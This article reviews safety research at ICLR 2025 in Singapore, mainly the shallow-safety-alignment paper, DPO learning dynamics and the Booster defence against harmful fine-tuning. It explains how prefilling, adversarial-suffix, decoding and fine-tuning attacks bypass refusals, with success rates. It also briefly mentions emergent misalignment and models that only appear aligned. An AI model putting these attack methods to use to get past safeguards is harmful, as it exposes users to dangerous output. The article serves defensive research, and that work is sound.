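# Safety and alignment at ICLR 2025 in Singapore, and the Singapore Conference on AI

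## The conference and the place of safety in its programme

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the main yearly conferences on machine learning. The name refers to the idea behind deep learning, in which a neural network learns to represent images, sound or text without features designed by hand. The first meeting took place in Scottsdale, Arizona, in 2013, and the thirteenth ran in Singapore from 24 to 28 April 2025. On 26 April, more than 100 researchers and officials met separately at the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI). They worked on a shared list of research priorities for AI safety that became the Singapore Consensus. AI safety is the field concerned with preventing AI systems from causing harm through accident, misuse or behaviour their developers did not intend.

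ICLR has grown very fast. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 489 submissions in 2017. ICLR's *2025 Fact Sheet* (2025) gives 11,603 for 2025, of which the conference accepted 3,704, or 32%. It puts attendance at 11,039 people from 85 countries, up from 6,533 in Vienna the year before. The largest groups in 2025 came from the United States (2,172), China (1,946) and Singapore (947).

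### Peer review and the kinds of session

Unlike most journals, ICLR reviews papers in public. On the OpenReview website, anyone can read a submission while reviewers are still judging it, as well as the reviews and the authors' replies. Authors and reviewers do not know each other's names during this stage. Reviewers score each paper from 1 to 10 and may change their scores after the authors reply. In 2025 the average score rose from 4.78 to 5.14 over the discussion period. An area chair, a senior researcher who handles about 14 papers, considers the reviews and discussion and recommends a decision.

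The record stays online afterwards, including rejected papers, so *Catalyst Papers* could draw on 36,113 submissions with their scores and decisions. The 32% is a share of all submissions, including the 2,993 that Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2025 Venue Overview* lists as withdrawn. Of the papers that stayed in until a decision, about 43% were accepted.

Growth has strained this system. Zou (2024), in *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback*, reported a 61% rise in submissions in one year and announced an AI agent that would suggest how reviewers could improve their reviews. ICLR tested the agent in a randomised trial, and *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) reports that it commented on more than 20,000 reviews. A worse problem arose a year later, when someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview during the review for ICLR 2026 and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs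 for a large share of the papers. Reports of threats and collusion followed immediately, and ICLR restored the scores from before the discussion and gave every paper a new area chair.

Most accepted papers appear only as posters. The authors stand beside a printed sheet for a session and explain the work to whoever stops. In 2025, ICLR selected 213 papers, about one in seventeen of those accepted, for orals, which are talks to an audience. A spotlight ranks between the two and is a poster that the programme committee singles out (Paper Copilot lists 380 of these, the fact sheet only 85). The organisers choose the invited speakers independently of submissions, and each speaker has an hour with the whole conference. Workshops come after the main programme. Each is a day-long meeting on one subject with its own organisers, speakers and call for papers. Workshop papers usually receive a lighter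 review and are not included in the 3,704 accepted papers.

### Terms that the papers share

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes the prompt and the text it has written so far, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next. Because each token becomes part of the input for those that follow, the opening words of an answer strongly influence the rest.

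Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare answers to the same question, and a second model learns from their choices to predict which answers people rate highly. The developer then trains the language model to give answers with a high predicted rating, usually with a penalty for departing too far from its earlier behaviour. *Safety alignment* is training, by these or other methods, that makes a model refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets the model to do what its safety alignment should have prevented.

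An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are available for anyone to download and modify. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can filter requests and fix faults, but anyone with a downloaded copy can remove the safety alignment by fine-tuning, and nobody can recall that copy.

### Safety among the accepted papers

Authors who submit to ICLR choose a primary area from a list. One of the areas in 2025 was "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations". This label appears in the sample of conference papers used in *InnoEval* (2026), a study of how to judge research ideas. The corresponding area in 2024 did not have "alignment" in its name. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) lists 535 papers for that year under societal considerations "including Fairness, Safety,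 Privacy".

The area is a poor measure of how much safety work ICLR included. It covers both a method for protecting medical records and a defence against jailbreaks, while interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, has its own area. Cybench, a test of how well language models can hack, was listed under datasets and benchmarks.

Silva (2026) gives a more useful count in *Whose Safety?*, using a language model to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety was a main concern of 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 and 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook AI ethics at 6.0%. ICLR supplied 3,703 of the 20,160 papers for 2025, but the percentage covers all ten conferences, and ICLR's own share could well be higher or lower. Silva files fairness and most privacy work under ethics and counts much interpretability research as safety, so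 the 6.4% does not correspond to ICLR's area. The labels from the first sorting are fairly reliable, but those from the second, in which the model decided whether safety was central to a paper, are less so. A second model agreed with them in 85% of cases, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

Silva's main complaint is that safety research ignores racial harm (only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers in the study mention race). Silva also found that 72% of the safety papers were about interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Only 28 papers in six years dealt mainly with controlling untrusted models, with scheming and deception, or with tests for dangerous capabilities and biological risk. These topics dominate public debate about advanced AI, but they had hardly entered the main conferences by 2025.

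Safety did well in the prizes. The awards committee started from 36 papers that had either a recommendation from an area chair or exceptional scores, and ICLR named three Outstanding Papers:

- *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, by Qi and colleagues, on safety alignment that changes little beyond the first words of an answer.
- *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, by Ren and Sutherland, on how training on one example shifts a model's answers to others.
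- *AlphaEdit*, by Fang and colleagues, a method for correcting facts stored in a model's parameters that confines each change to directions which leave the knowledge worth keeping undisturbed.

All three papers are about changing an existing language model. The honourable mentions covered a wider range of topics. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* measures what each piece of training data contributes, *SAM 2* picks out objects in images and video, and *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* makes language models cheaper to run.

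### The invited talks

Two of the six invited talks had safety in their titles. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, opened the conference with *Building Safe and Robust AI Systems*. His abstract starts from the premise that developers must be able to strictly enforce their policies on a model, and that attackers have so far been able to get round those policies. He describes work on resisting jailbreaks and on safety pretraining, which tries to build in safe behaviour from the first stage of training instead of correcting the model later. He also describes work that aims to stop undesirable distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of another.

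Kolter spent most of his talk on subjects other than safety. *My experience at ICLR 2025* (2025), an attendee's diary, calls it a talk "about impactful academic research". Kolter reviewed ten years of his own group's work and asked why so much of it had mattered less than the ICLR papers of 2015. For example, his group had found ways to guarantee that tiny changes to an image would not fool a classifier. The guarantees were expensive and reduced accuracy, and companies preferred models that were good enough. Safety was the last of the talk's four strands, and he said academics might be working only on its superficial problems.

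Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, kept closer to her title, *Towards Building Safe and Secure AI*. Her abstract covers the risks of AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, and especially their misuse in cyberattacks. Her argument, which she also made in related talks, is that an attacker can fail many times and needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to write a repair, test it and install it on machines all over the world. AI that makes flaws easier to find may therefore help attackers first. Song's preferred answer is software that comes with a mathematical proof of its security, with AI doing much of the proving. She also called for AI policy to be based on scientific evidence about risks, which is close to what SCAI set out to supply.

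The other four speakers dealt mainly with how to build capable systems or explain intelligence, and safety was a minor topic in their talks. Song-Chun Zhu proposed making general AI safe through morality and social norms that emerge from an agent's own values, and Tim Rocktäschel mentioned automated red-teaming as one use of self-improving systems.

### The workshops

ICLR increased its workshops from 20 to 40 in 2025 by holding them over two days. Sui, Alquier and colleagues report in *Workshops at ICLR 2025* that there were 122 proposals, each with at least three reviews. Proposals had to meet six fixed requirements, including rules on conflicts of interest and room for contributed papers. The chairs then judged the best proposals on softer criteria. They tried to avoid having the same speakers at many workshops and to include organisers from the Asia-Pacific region.

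None of the 40 workshop titles contains the word "safety". The closest to a general safety workshop was *Building Trust in LLMs and LLM Applications* (LLMs are large language models), held on 28 April and organised by people from Columbia, Harvard, the University of Maryland and Adobe. Its topics included benchmarks, robustness, fairness, guardrails, regulation and unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. The invited speakers were Reza Shokri, Yoshua Bengio, Shayne Longpre, Edoardo Debenedetti and Jonas Geiping. Shokri is known for work on what models leak about their training data, and Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, now works largely on AI risk.

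The workshop showed about a hundred posters over two sessions, some only loosely related to "trust". One explained how language models use trigonometry to do addition. Others bear directly on the papers in the next sections. *SafeMERGE* merges selected layers of models to try to preserve safety alignment despite fine-tuning, and a poster by Kazdan and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can undermine a model's refusals. Another, *Red Teaming for Trust*, tested models across the languages and cultures of the Asia-Pacific region.

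*Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* questioned the usual assumption that people's values are fixed and the only task is to fit the model to them. Alongside the familiar work of getting human goals into a system through feedback and training, its organisers wanted research on the people who use it. This would study how users learn what a system can and cannot do, whether they can check and correct it, and how their habits and preferences change as they use it. Such research belongs as much to psychology and interface design as to machine learning. It also makes success harder to measure, because a model trained on people's ratings may be following preferences that earlier models helped to form.

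Several narrower workshops addressed parts of the safety problem. *VerifAI* was about combining AI with formal verification, which uses proofs to establish that a program does what it should. A workshop on watermarking covered hidden marks that let a detector recognise machine-made text or images, and *Quantify Uncertainty and Hallucination in Foundation Models* covered models that state falsehoods with confidence. The *Second Workshop on Representational Alignment* used "alignment" in a different sense, to mean similarity between the ways people and machines represent the world.

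### Events around the conference

Much of the talk about catastrophic risk took place outside the official programme. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research, held its *Singapore Alignment Workshop* (2025) on 23 April, the day before ICLR opened. The programme committee came from Stanford, MIT, IIIT Hyderabad and FAR.AI. The published list has 29 talks. Owain Evans spoke on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Jacob Pfau and Martín Soto spoke on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Jiaming Ji spoke on models that only appear to share their developers' aims. Bengio presented "Scientist AI", his proposal for systems that explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Kolter spoke on making a model's outputs useless for distillation, a topic from his ICLR abstract.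 Other talks covered the European Union's AI Act and the White House's AI plans.

Bengio and Longpre spoke both here and at *Building Trust*, and Bengio and Song also appeared at a separate meeting on 23 April, the Large Model Safety Workshop.

| Date | Official ICLR programme | Held around it |
|---|---|---|
| Wed 23 April | – | FAR.AI's Singapore Alignment Workshop; Large Model Safety Workshop |
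| Thu 24 April | Invited talks by Kolter and Zhu; papers | – |
| Fri 25 April | Invited talks by Yi Ma and Song; papers | – |
| Sat 26 April | Invited talks by Danqi Chen and Rocktäschel; papers | Singapore Conference on AI |
| Sun 27 April | Workshops, first day | – |
| Mon 28 April | Workshops, second day, with *Building Trust in LLMs* | – |

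## The prize-winning paper on shallow safety alignment

When a chat model refuses a dangerous request, it nearly always does so in its first few words. In *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue that safety alignment makes a model likely to open with a refusal but changes little of what it could say after that. They call this shallow safety alignment and use it to explain why several different attacks work. Five of the eight authors were at Princeton University and three at Google DeepMind.

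The paper's four reviewers scored it 10, 8, 10 and 10, the highest average of any submission to the conference. It was then one of 36 candidates considered by ICLR's nine-member awards committee. Committee members first reviewed the candidates and picked finalists. All nine then read the finalists and ranked them on factors such as theoretical insight, practical impact, writing and experimental rigour. The programme chairs confirmed the result.

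### Comparing an aligned model with its base version

The experiments use two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. Each comes in a base version, which has only learned to predict text, and a chat version with safety alignment. The main test set is HEx-PHI, a list of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counts as harmful. The attack success rate is the share of answers that get a 5 during an attack.

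The chat models' refusals usually begin the same way. Llama's answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma's with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Qi and colleagues then started the base models' answers with such phrases and let the models continue, without changing any parameters. With no added opening, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. This fell to 16.4% after "I cannot" and 2.1% after "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the corresponding figures were 85.4%, 8.7% and 1.0%. In ordinary text, people who begin by refusing rarely go on to help, and base models learn that pattern. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making it likely to open with a refusal.

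To see whether existing models take this shortcut, the authors compared each chat model with its base version at every token position. Their measure is KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which expresses how far one probability distribution departs from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{v}P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Here P(v) is the chat model's probability that the next token is v, Q(v) is the base model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. Suppose there were only two possible tokens, and the chat model gave the refusal token a probability of 0.9. The divergence would be about 1.76 if the base model's probability for that token were 0.1, but about 0.04 if it were 0.8.

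The comparison needed harmful answers, which the chat models do not readily produce, so the researchers took them from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave both models in each pair the same instruction and the same harmful answer up to a given point, then compared the models' predictions for the next token. In both pairs, the predictions diverged sharply over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. So once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model's predictions are much closer to those of a model that never had safety training.

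"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" attributes shallow alignment to the training data. People who write example answers for fine-tuning do not start a harmful answer and then refuse. In RLHF, the model's own answers are rated. Once the model has learned to open with refusals, hardly any of its answers begin harmfully, so it is almost never penalised for continuing one that does.

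### One cause for several weaknesses

If the protection sits in the opening words, an attacker only has to get past them. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the beginning of the model's answer. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama chat model completed it harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and given forty tokens, in 57.0%. Adversarial suffix attacks add text found by automated search to the request. The search is usually only for text that makes the model begin its answer agreeably, which is enough if the model then goes on to give the harmful answer. Decoding attacks vary the settings used to pick each token until one answer happens to lack the usual refusal.

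Qi and colleagues offer a single explanation for these attacks, which they say does not cover every weakness. They did not discover the attacks, and other researchers had already noticed that fine-tuning acts mostly on the start of an answer.

The same explanation applies to *harmful fine-tuning*, which is fine-tuning on data that removes a model's safety alignment, whether on purpose or by accident. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful questions and answers and measured the effect at each token position. Training has the strongest effect on tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. In an aligned model, these are the first tokens of a harmful answer, because a refusal is much more likely at that point. The early tokens therefore produced the largest gradients (the signals used to adjust the parameters during training), and the model's predictions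 also changed most there. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates and 87.9% after six.

Training on harmless data caused some of the same damage. Ten updates on a set of dialogue summaries raised the rate to 22.1%, and more than 600 raised it only to 25.5%. Chat models assign high probability to stock openings such as an offer to help, which the summaries lack. The paper's hypothesis is that training makes large corrections at these opening positions and disrupts refusals as well. The early rise is consistent with this, but the paper does not test the hypothesis separately.

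### Training a model to recover

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If safety training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero, the whole answer also has probability zero. But the remaining tokens may still be certain once the first is in place, so anyone who can supply that token gets the rest of the answer. Deeper alignment would also have to lower the probability of those later tokens when the first is already there.

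"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" proposes training models on *safety recovery examples*. Each contains a harmful request, the first few tokens of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal, which the model learns to produce from that point. Half of the time the harmful beginning is left out, and otherwise its length is a random number from 1 to 100 tokens. The researchers used 256 such examples, mixed with ordinary questions and the model's own earlier answers to them, to preserve its normal behaviour. Because Meta has not released the data behind Llama's safety alignment, they had to add this training to the finished chat model instead of including it from the start.

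Prefilling attacks with forty tokens then succeeded in 4.5% of cases instead of 57.0%. On HEx-PHI, the success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% for adversarial suffixes and from 54.9% to 11.3% for decoding attacks. An attack that disguises requests as programming tasks still worked 53.5% of the time, down from 82.5%. The model lost little usefulness. Its win rate against a reference model on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, and its scores for knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding changed by about a point or less.

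The authors also varied the maximum length of the harmful beginnings used in training. The table shows the percentage of prefilling attacks that succeeded.

| Longest harmful beginning in training | Attack with 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens | 160 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery training | 42.1 | 56.1 | 57.0 | 47.9 |
| 5 tokens | 3.0 | 30.6 | 41.8 | 40.0 |
| 25 tokens | 0.9 | 6.4 | 15.2 | 22.7 |
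| 100 tokens | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 6.7 |

The protection extends somewhat beyond the number of harmful tokens used in training, then fades. A model trained to recover from 5 harmful tokens is almost as vulnerable to 160 as a model without this training. This looks more like a response learned over a limited number of tokens than a general ability to notice that an answer has gone wrong.

One conference reviewer rated the paper 10 but still asked whether such incoherent examples might harm the model's learning (review reproduced in *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025). The small losses on the benchmarks suggest that they don't, at least for this model and this amount of data.

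### Limiting change in the first tokens

Recovery training gave only modest protection against deliberate harmful fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate was 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the ordinary chat model. For this problem Qi and colleagues changed the objective of fine-tuning itself:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

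In the formula, x is a request from the fine-tuning data D, y is the answer to it, and y_t is the answer's token at position t. The fraction compares this token's probability in the model being trained with its probability in the original aligned model, which stays fixed. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β_t sets how strongly the objective keeps the model close to the original at position t.

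The gradient is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, except that each token's term is multiplied by a weight of 2(1 − σ(β ln r)), where r is the ratio in the fraction. At the start r is 1, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. Once a token's probability has doubled, the weight drops to 0.40 with β = 2 but only to 0.97 with β = 0.1. After a tenfold rise, the weights are about 0.02 and 0.89.

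Limiting the ratio hinders harmful openings much more than useful ones. If the aligned model gives a harmful opening a probability of 0.001, that probability has to grow hundreds of times before the opening becomes likely, and with β = 2 the training signal has almost vanished long before then. The probability of a useful opening that starts at 0.3 can only slightly more than triple, so the limit hinders it much less.

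The authors set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all the rest. They compared this with using one value throughout, again on the Llama chat model:

| Fine-tuning objective | Attack success after harmful examples | Accuracy after fine-tuning on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 41.7% |
| β = 0.1 for every token | 86.2% | 39.4% |
| β = 2 for every token | 0.5% | 2.1% |
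| Tight on the first five tokens only | 4.6% | 37.4% |

A tight limit on every token keeps the model safe but ruins the fine-tuning. Limiting only five tokens gives most of the safety, and Llama scores about four points lower on the mathematics test than it does without the limit. Its accuracy before any fine-tuning was 25.5%. Gemma lost nothing on that test, and attacks on it succeeded 1.9% of the time instead of 81.6%. This is probably the paper's best evidence for its main claim, since protecting five positions would hardly help if safety depended equally on every position.

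The results in the table depend on starting training with ten updates of gradually increasing size. Every weight starts at 1, so the first updates can otherwise do damage before the limit takes effect. Without this gradual start, the attack success rate on Llama was 29.1% with the harmful examples, and 69.6% in another attack that trains the model to see itself as absolutely obedient.

The method also requires the company to run the fine-tuning, so it suits a provider that lets customers adapt a model on its own servers but cannot protect an open-weight model. Booster, which the next section describes, acts earlier, during the safety alignment itself. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) also protects a few tokens during fine-tuning, but chooses them by how differently the aligned and base models score them.

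### Why alignment stays shallow

Two later papers look for the cause in the mathematics of training. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, published at the AAAI conference in 2026, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues argue that the early tokens of an answer get a stronger training signal because they influence every later prediction, while later tokens count only towards their own. They identify tokens that the base model still rates higher than the aligned model does, most of which are punctuation, formatting and common words. Penalising these tokens during generation cut the success of a short prefilling attack on Llama-3.1-8B from 47.5% to 0.2%. This is good evidence that the leftover preferences matter, but weaker evidence for their explanation of where those preferences come from. Some of the counts also compare the base version of Llama 3.1 with the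 chat version of Llama 3, so the change of version may explain part of the difference.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives shallow alignment from a model's tendency to continue whatever it has begun. After "I cannot", a base model already gives the rest of a refusal high probability, so training barely changes its predictions at later positions. The argument covers ordinary fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It fits the experiment with refusal openings very well and also explains why recovery examples help, since they put a refusal where the model would otherwise be unlikely to produce one.

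*Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) places the decision to refuse even earlier. Chat software inserts a fixed piece of text, the chat template, between a user's request and the model's answer to mark whose turn it is. In six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, harmful requests shifted the model's attention away from the request and towards the template. The researchers then replaced some of the model's internal values during a harmful request with values recorded during a harmless one. This moved the models towards compliance more when done at the template than at the request. The model therefore seems to have largely decided whether to refuse before it writes the first token of its answer. Leong and colleagues also found that common jailbreaks disturb the signals at the template.

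### Newer models and longer attacks

The original experiments are clearly limited, covering only two families of small models and using GPT-4 as the only judge. Two AI reviewers that Sahu and colleagues built criticised both limits. One recommended a poster and the other a spotlight, both below the oral that the paper received. Prateek Mittal, one of the paper's senior authors, told O'Regan (2025), in *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, that deeper alignment is necessary for stronger defences but not sufficient. His colleague Peter Henderson called the trade-off between safety and usefulness "a careful balancing act".

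Small models released later have the same weakness, often to a greater degree. Bach and colleagues report that prefilling attacks succeeded against Llama-2-7B in 23.0% of cases, Llama-3.1-8B in 90.1% and Qwen-3-8B in 96.1%. Their training method reduced these rates to 0.5%, 14.8% and 16.4%. They also tried recovery training on Llama 2, and it reduced the rate to 0.8%.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) presents the most serious challenge to recovery training. The researchers began models' answers with up to 2,500 tokens of harmful text, far more than the original paper used. Given 500 tokens, Gemma-2-9B with recovery training refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the test set, while the same model without it almost never refused. This is a large improvement, but the researchers conclude that deep alignment "merely pushes the failure point deeper",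 as the fading protection in the original paper's table had already suggested. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from Anthropic, refused less than 25% of the time after only 100 tokens. That result also bears on the objection of the conference reviewer, who found it hard to imagine an attacker supplying the start of an answer to a model in real use. The figures may be somewhat too pessimistic, because the researchers looked for stock refusal phrases only in the next 50 tokens and would have missed refusals that came later or were worded differently.

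Their remedy uses the chat template, which Leong and colleagues had identified as a weak point. It inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn at intervals during an answer, which often causes the model to refuse. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. On open-weight models, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state at the marker stopped nearly all harmful answers at every length, with few false alarms on harmless tasks. The model's internal state therefore still indicates that an answer is harmful well after the opening, although ordinary generation makes little use of that information.

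Work from 2026 mostly takes shallow alignment as established and tries to overcome it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains in stages and measures how much less likely each unsafe token becomes. Averaged over tokens 20 to 100, this suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on a logarithmic scale. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the conversation and commit to a decision before it replies, and the effect of training is greatest around that decision. *SAVeR²* (2026) works with reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and reports that KL divergence stays high throughout on safety questions. However, Qi and colleagues warn that KL divergence measures how far a model has moved from its base version, not whether it has become safer.

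Outsiders also cannot repeat the token-by-token comparison on most commercial models, because it requires access to the base version. For those models there are only tests of behaviour, such as the one on Claude Sonnet 4. Neither that study nor the one by Bach and colleagues includes a model released after 2025.

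## Four other studies of how training shapes a model's behaviour

Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes the first words of an answer. Four other studies at ICLR 2025 examine other side effects of training. Good answers can become less likely, refusals can disappear after fine-tuning on a customer's data, wrong answers can become more convincing, and learning to reason at length can make a model less safe.

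### Why preferred answers become less likely

In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a developer trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without the separate model of people's ratings that RLHF uses. For a request x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, the loss is:

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

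Here π_θ is the model being trained, π_ref is a fixed copy from before DPO, and β controls how closely the model stays to that copy. The loss falls whenever the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. For example, it falls if the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one a hundredth as likely.

Several groups had noticed that long DPO training does reduce the probability of both answers. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, set out to find where the lost probability goes. Their Outstanding Paper, which was also an oral, starts from a formula for how one training step on an example (x_u, y_u) changes the model's predictions for another input x_o:

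$$\Delta\log\pi(y\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\,A(x_o)\,K(x_o,x_u)\,G(x_u,y_u)$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. G is the gap between the model's current prediction and the target, which gives the direction and strength of the update. A depends only on the model's current probabilities for x_o. K measures how similarly the model treats the two inputs, and therefore how much training on one affects its prediction for the other. For instance, training a network on a picture of a handwritten 4 makes it slightly more likely to read a 9 as a 4.

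The formula also suggests one reason language models make false statements. During ordinary fine-tuning, the correct answer to one question became steadily more likely as an answer to unrelated questions. A model may therefore answer a question with phrases or facts from an unrelated training example.

DPO adds a downward push on the rejected answer, and this is where the *softmax* matters. A softmax turns the model's scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and training takes one gradient step of size 1 against the third:

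1. The scores change by +0.80, +0.15 and −0.95. Each answer's score rises by its current probability, and the third also loses 1.
2. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its change gives about 1.78, 0.17 and 0.02.
3. Dividing by their sum gives about 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

The second answer falls from 0.15 to 0.09 although the step did not target it. It loses more probability than the third, and the first answer gains what the other two lose. A step of the same size against the first answer would have raised the other two, giving probabilities of about 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06.

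Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. They prove that, in a simple classifier, the targeted option always becomes less likely and the most likely of the other options always becomes more likely. When one option has most of the probability, as is common in language models, nearly all the remaining options also become less likely. The effect is strongest when the targeted option was already unlikely. DPO often uses answers written in advance by people or other models, so even the preferred answer may be unlikely for the model being trained, like the second answer in the example.

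The example leaves out DPO's upward push on the preferred answer. That push can cancel squeezing where the two answers share the same preceding text, but the authors expect squeezing to dominate where the preceding text differs. They left a full analysis of the two pushes to later work.

Their experiments used six models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters and 5,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets. They tracked the probabilities of the original answers, rephrased versions, answers to other questions and random strings of words. Nearly all of these probabilities fell during DPO, while the average log-probability of the tokens the model ranked highest rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. This may explain why models sometimes repeat the same phrases after preference training.

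The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer so unlikely. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT favoured the resulting model over the ordinary one in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did so in 60%. After six passes, Claude favoured it in only 54%. The size of the benefit therefore depends on the judge and on when training stops.

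Later work treats the effect as a practical problem. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes it as widely observed and links it to reduced safety. The paper changes how training updates the parameters without changing the loss function. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the loss function instead, and the probability of the preferred answers falls less. Its main tests cover one model and one dataset, and the condition it derives for avoiding the fall is necessary but may not be sufficient.

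*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) warns developers against judging progress by the margin between preferred and rejected answers, because the margin can grow while the probabilities of both fall. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Ren extends the earlier analysis to a form of reinforcement learning in which the model trains on new answers it generates.

### Preparing a model for harmful fine-tuning

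A provider has to apply Qi and colleagues' limit on the first tokens each time it fine-tunes a model. In *Booster*, an oral paper, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) instead try to prepare the model once, during safety alignment. They consider a company that fine-tunes its model on data from customers, some of whom include harmful examples that the company cannot separate from the rest.

Booster adds a second term to the alignment loss:

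$$\min_w\; f(w)+\lambda\left(h(w)-h\!\left(w-\alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\right)\right)$$

The model's parameters are w. The loss f is low when the model refuses harmful requests, and h is low when it gives harmful answers to them. Subtracting the gradient ∇h moves the parameters a distance α in the direction that reduces h fastest, which simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning. The bracket measures how much that step reduces h, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. If the step reduces h from 2.0 to 1.5, the penalty is 0.5λ, but if it reduces h only to 1.9, the penalty is 0.1λ. Training therefore favours parameters from which a harmful step reduces h only a little.

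An exact calculation would need second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a large model. Huang and colleagues use an approximation that needs three gradients per step instead of one. The penalty applies only to how fast h falls, so h can still start low. In their tests, h began lower with Booster than with ordinary alignment but fell much more slowly during fine-tuning.

In the main test, the researchers aligned Llama-2-7B, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to new harmful instructions that a moderation model classed as unsafe. The table compares Booster with Vaccine, another method applied during alignment, and Lisa, which works during fine-tuning. The last task used 700 examples.

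| Fine-tuning task | No defence | Vaccine | Lisa | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 33.7 | 28.3 | 23.7 | 8.3 |
| Topics of news stories | 30.7 | 25.2 | 16.8 | 7.1 |
| School mathematics | 14.8 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| General instructions | 40.7 | 43.4 | 14.3 | 36.7 |

Booster protects very well on the two classification tasks but only a little on general instructions, arguably the task closest to everyday chatbot use. Averaged over all four tasks, its score is 14.6 and Lisa's is 15.0. Booster better preserves accuracy on the customer's own task, averaging 60.7% against Lisa's 57.2%. It also worked on two newer models in the film-review test, reducing the score from 64.3 to 11.2 on Gemma-2-9B and from 25.5 to 1.6 on Qwen2-7B.

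The protection weakens as the attack grows. When 20% of the data was harmful, the score was 25.5, compared with 61.7 without a defence. With 2,500 examples, still 10% harmful, it was 50.9, compared with 75.3 without a defence.

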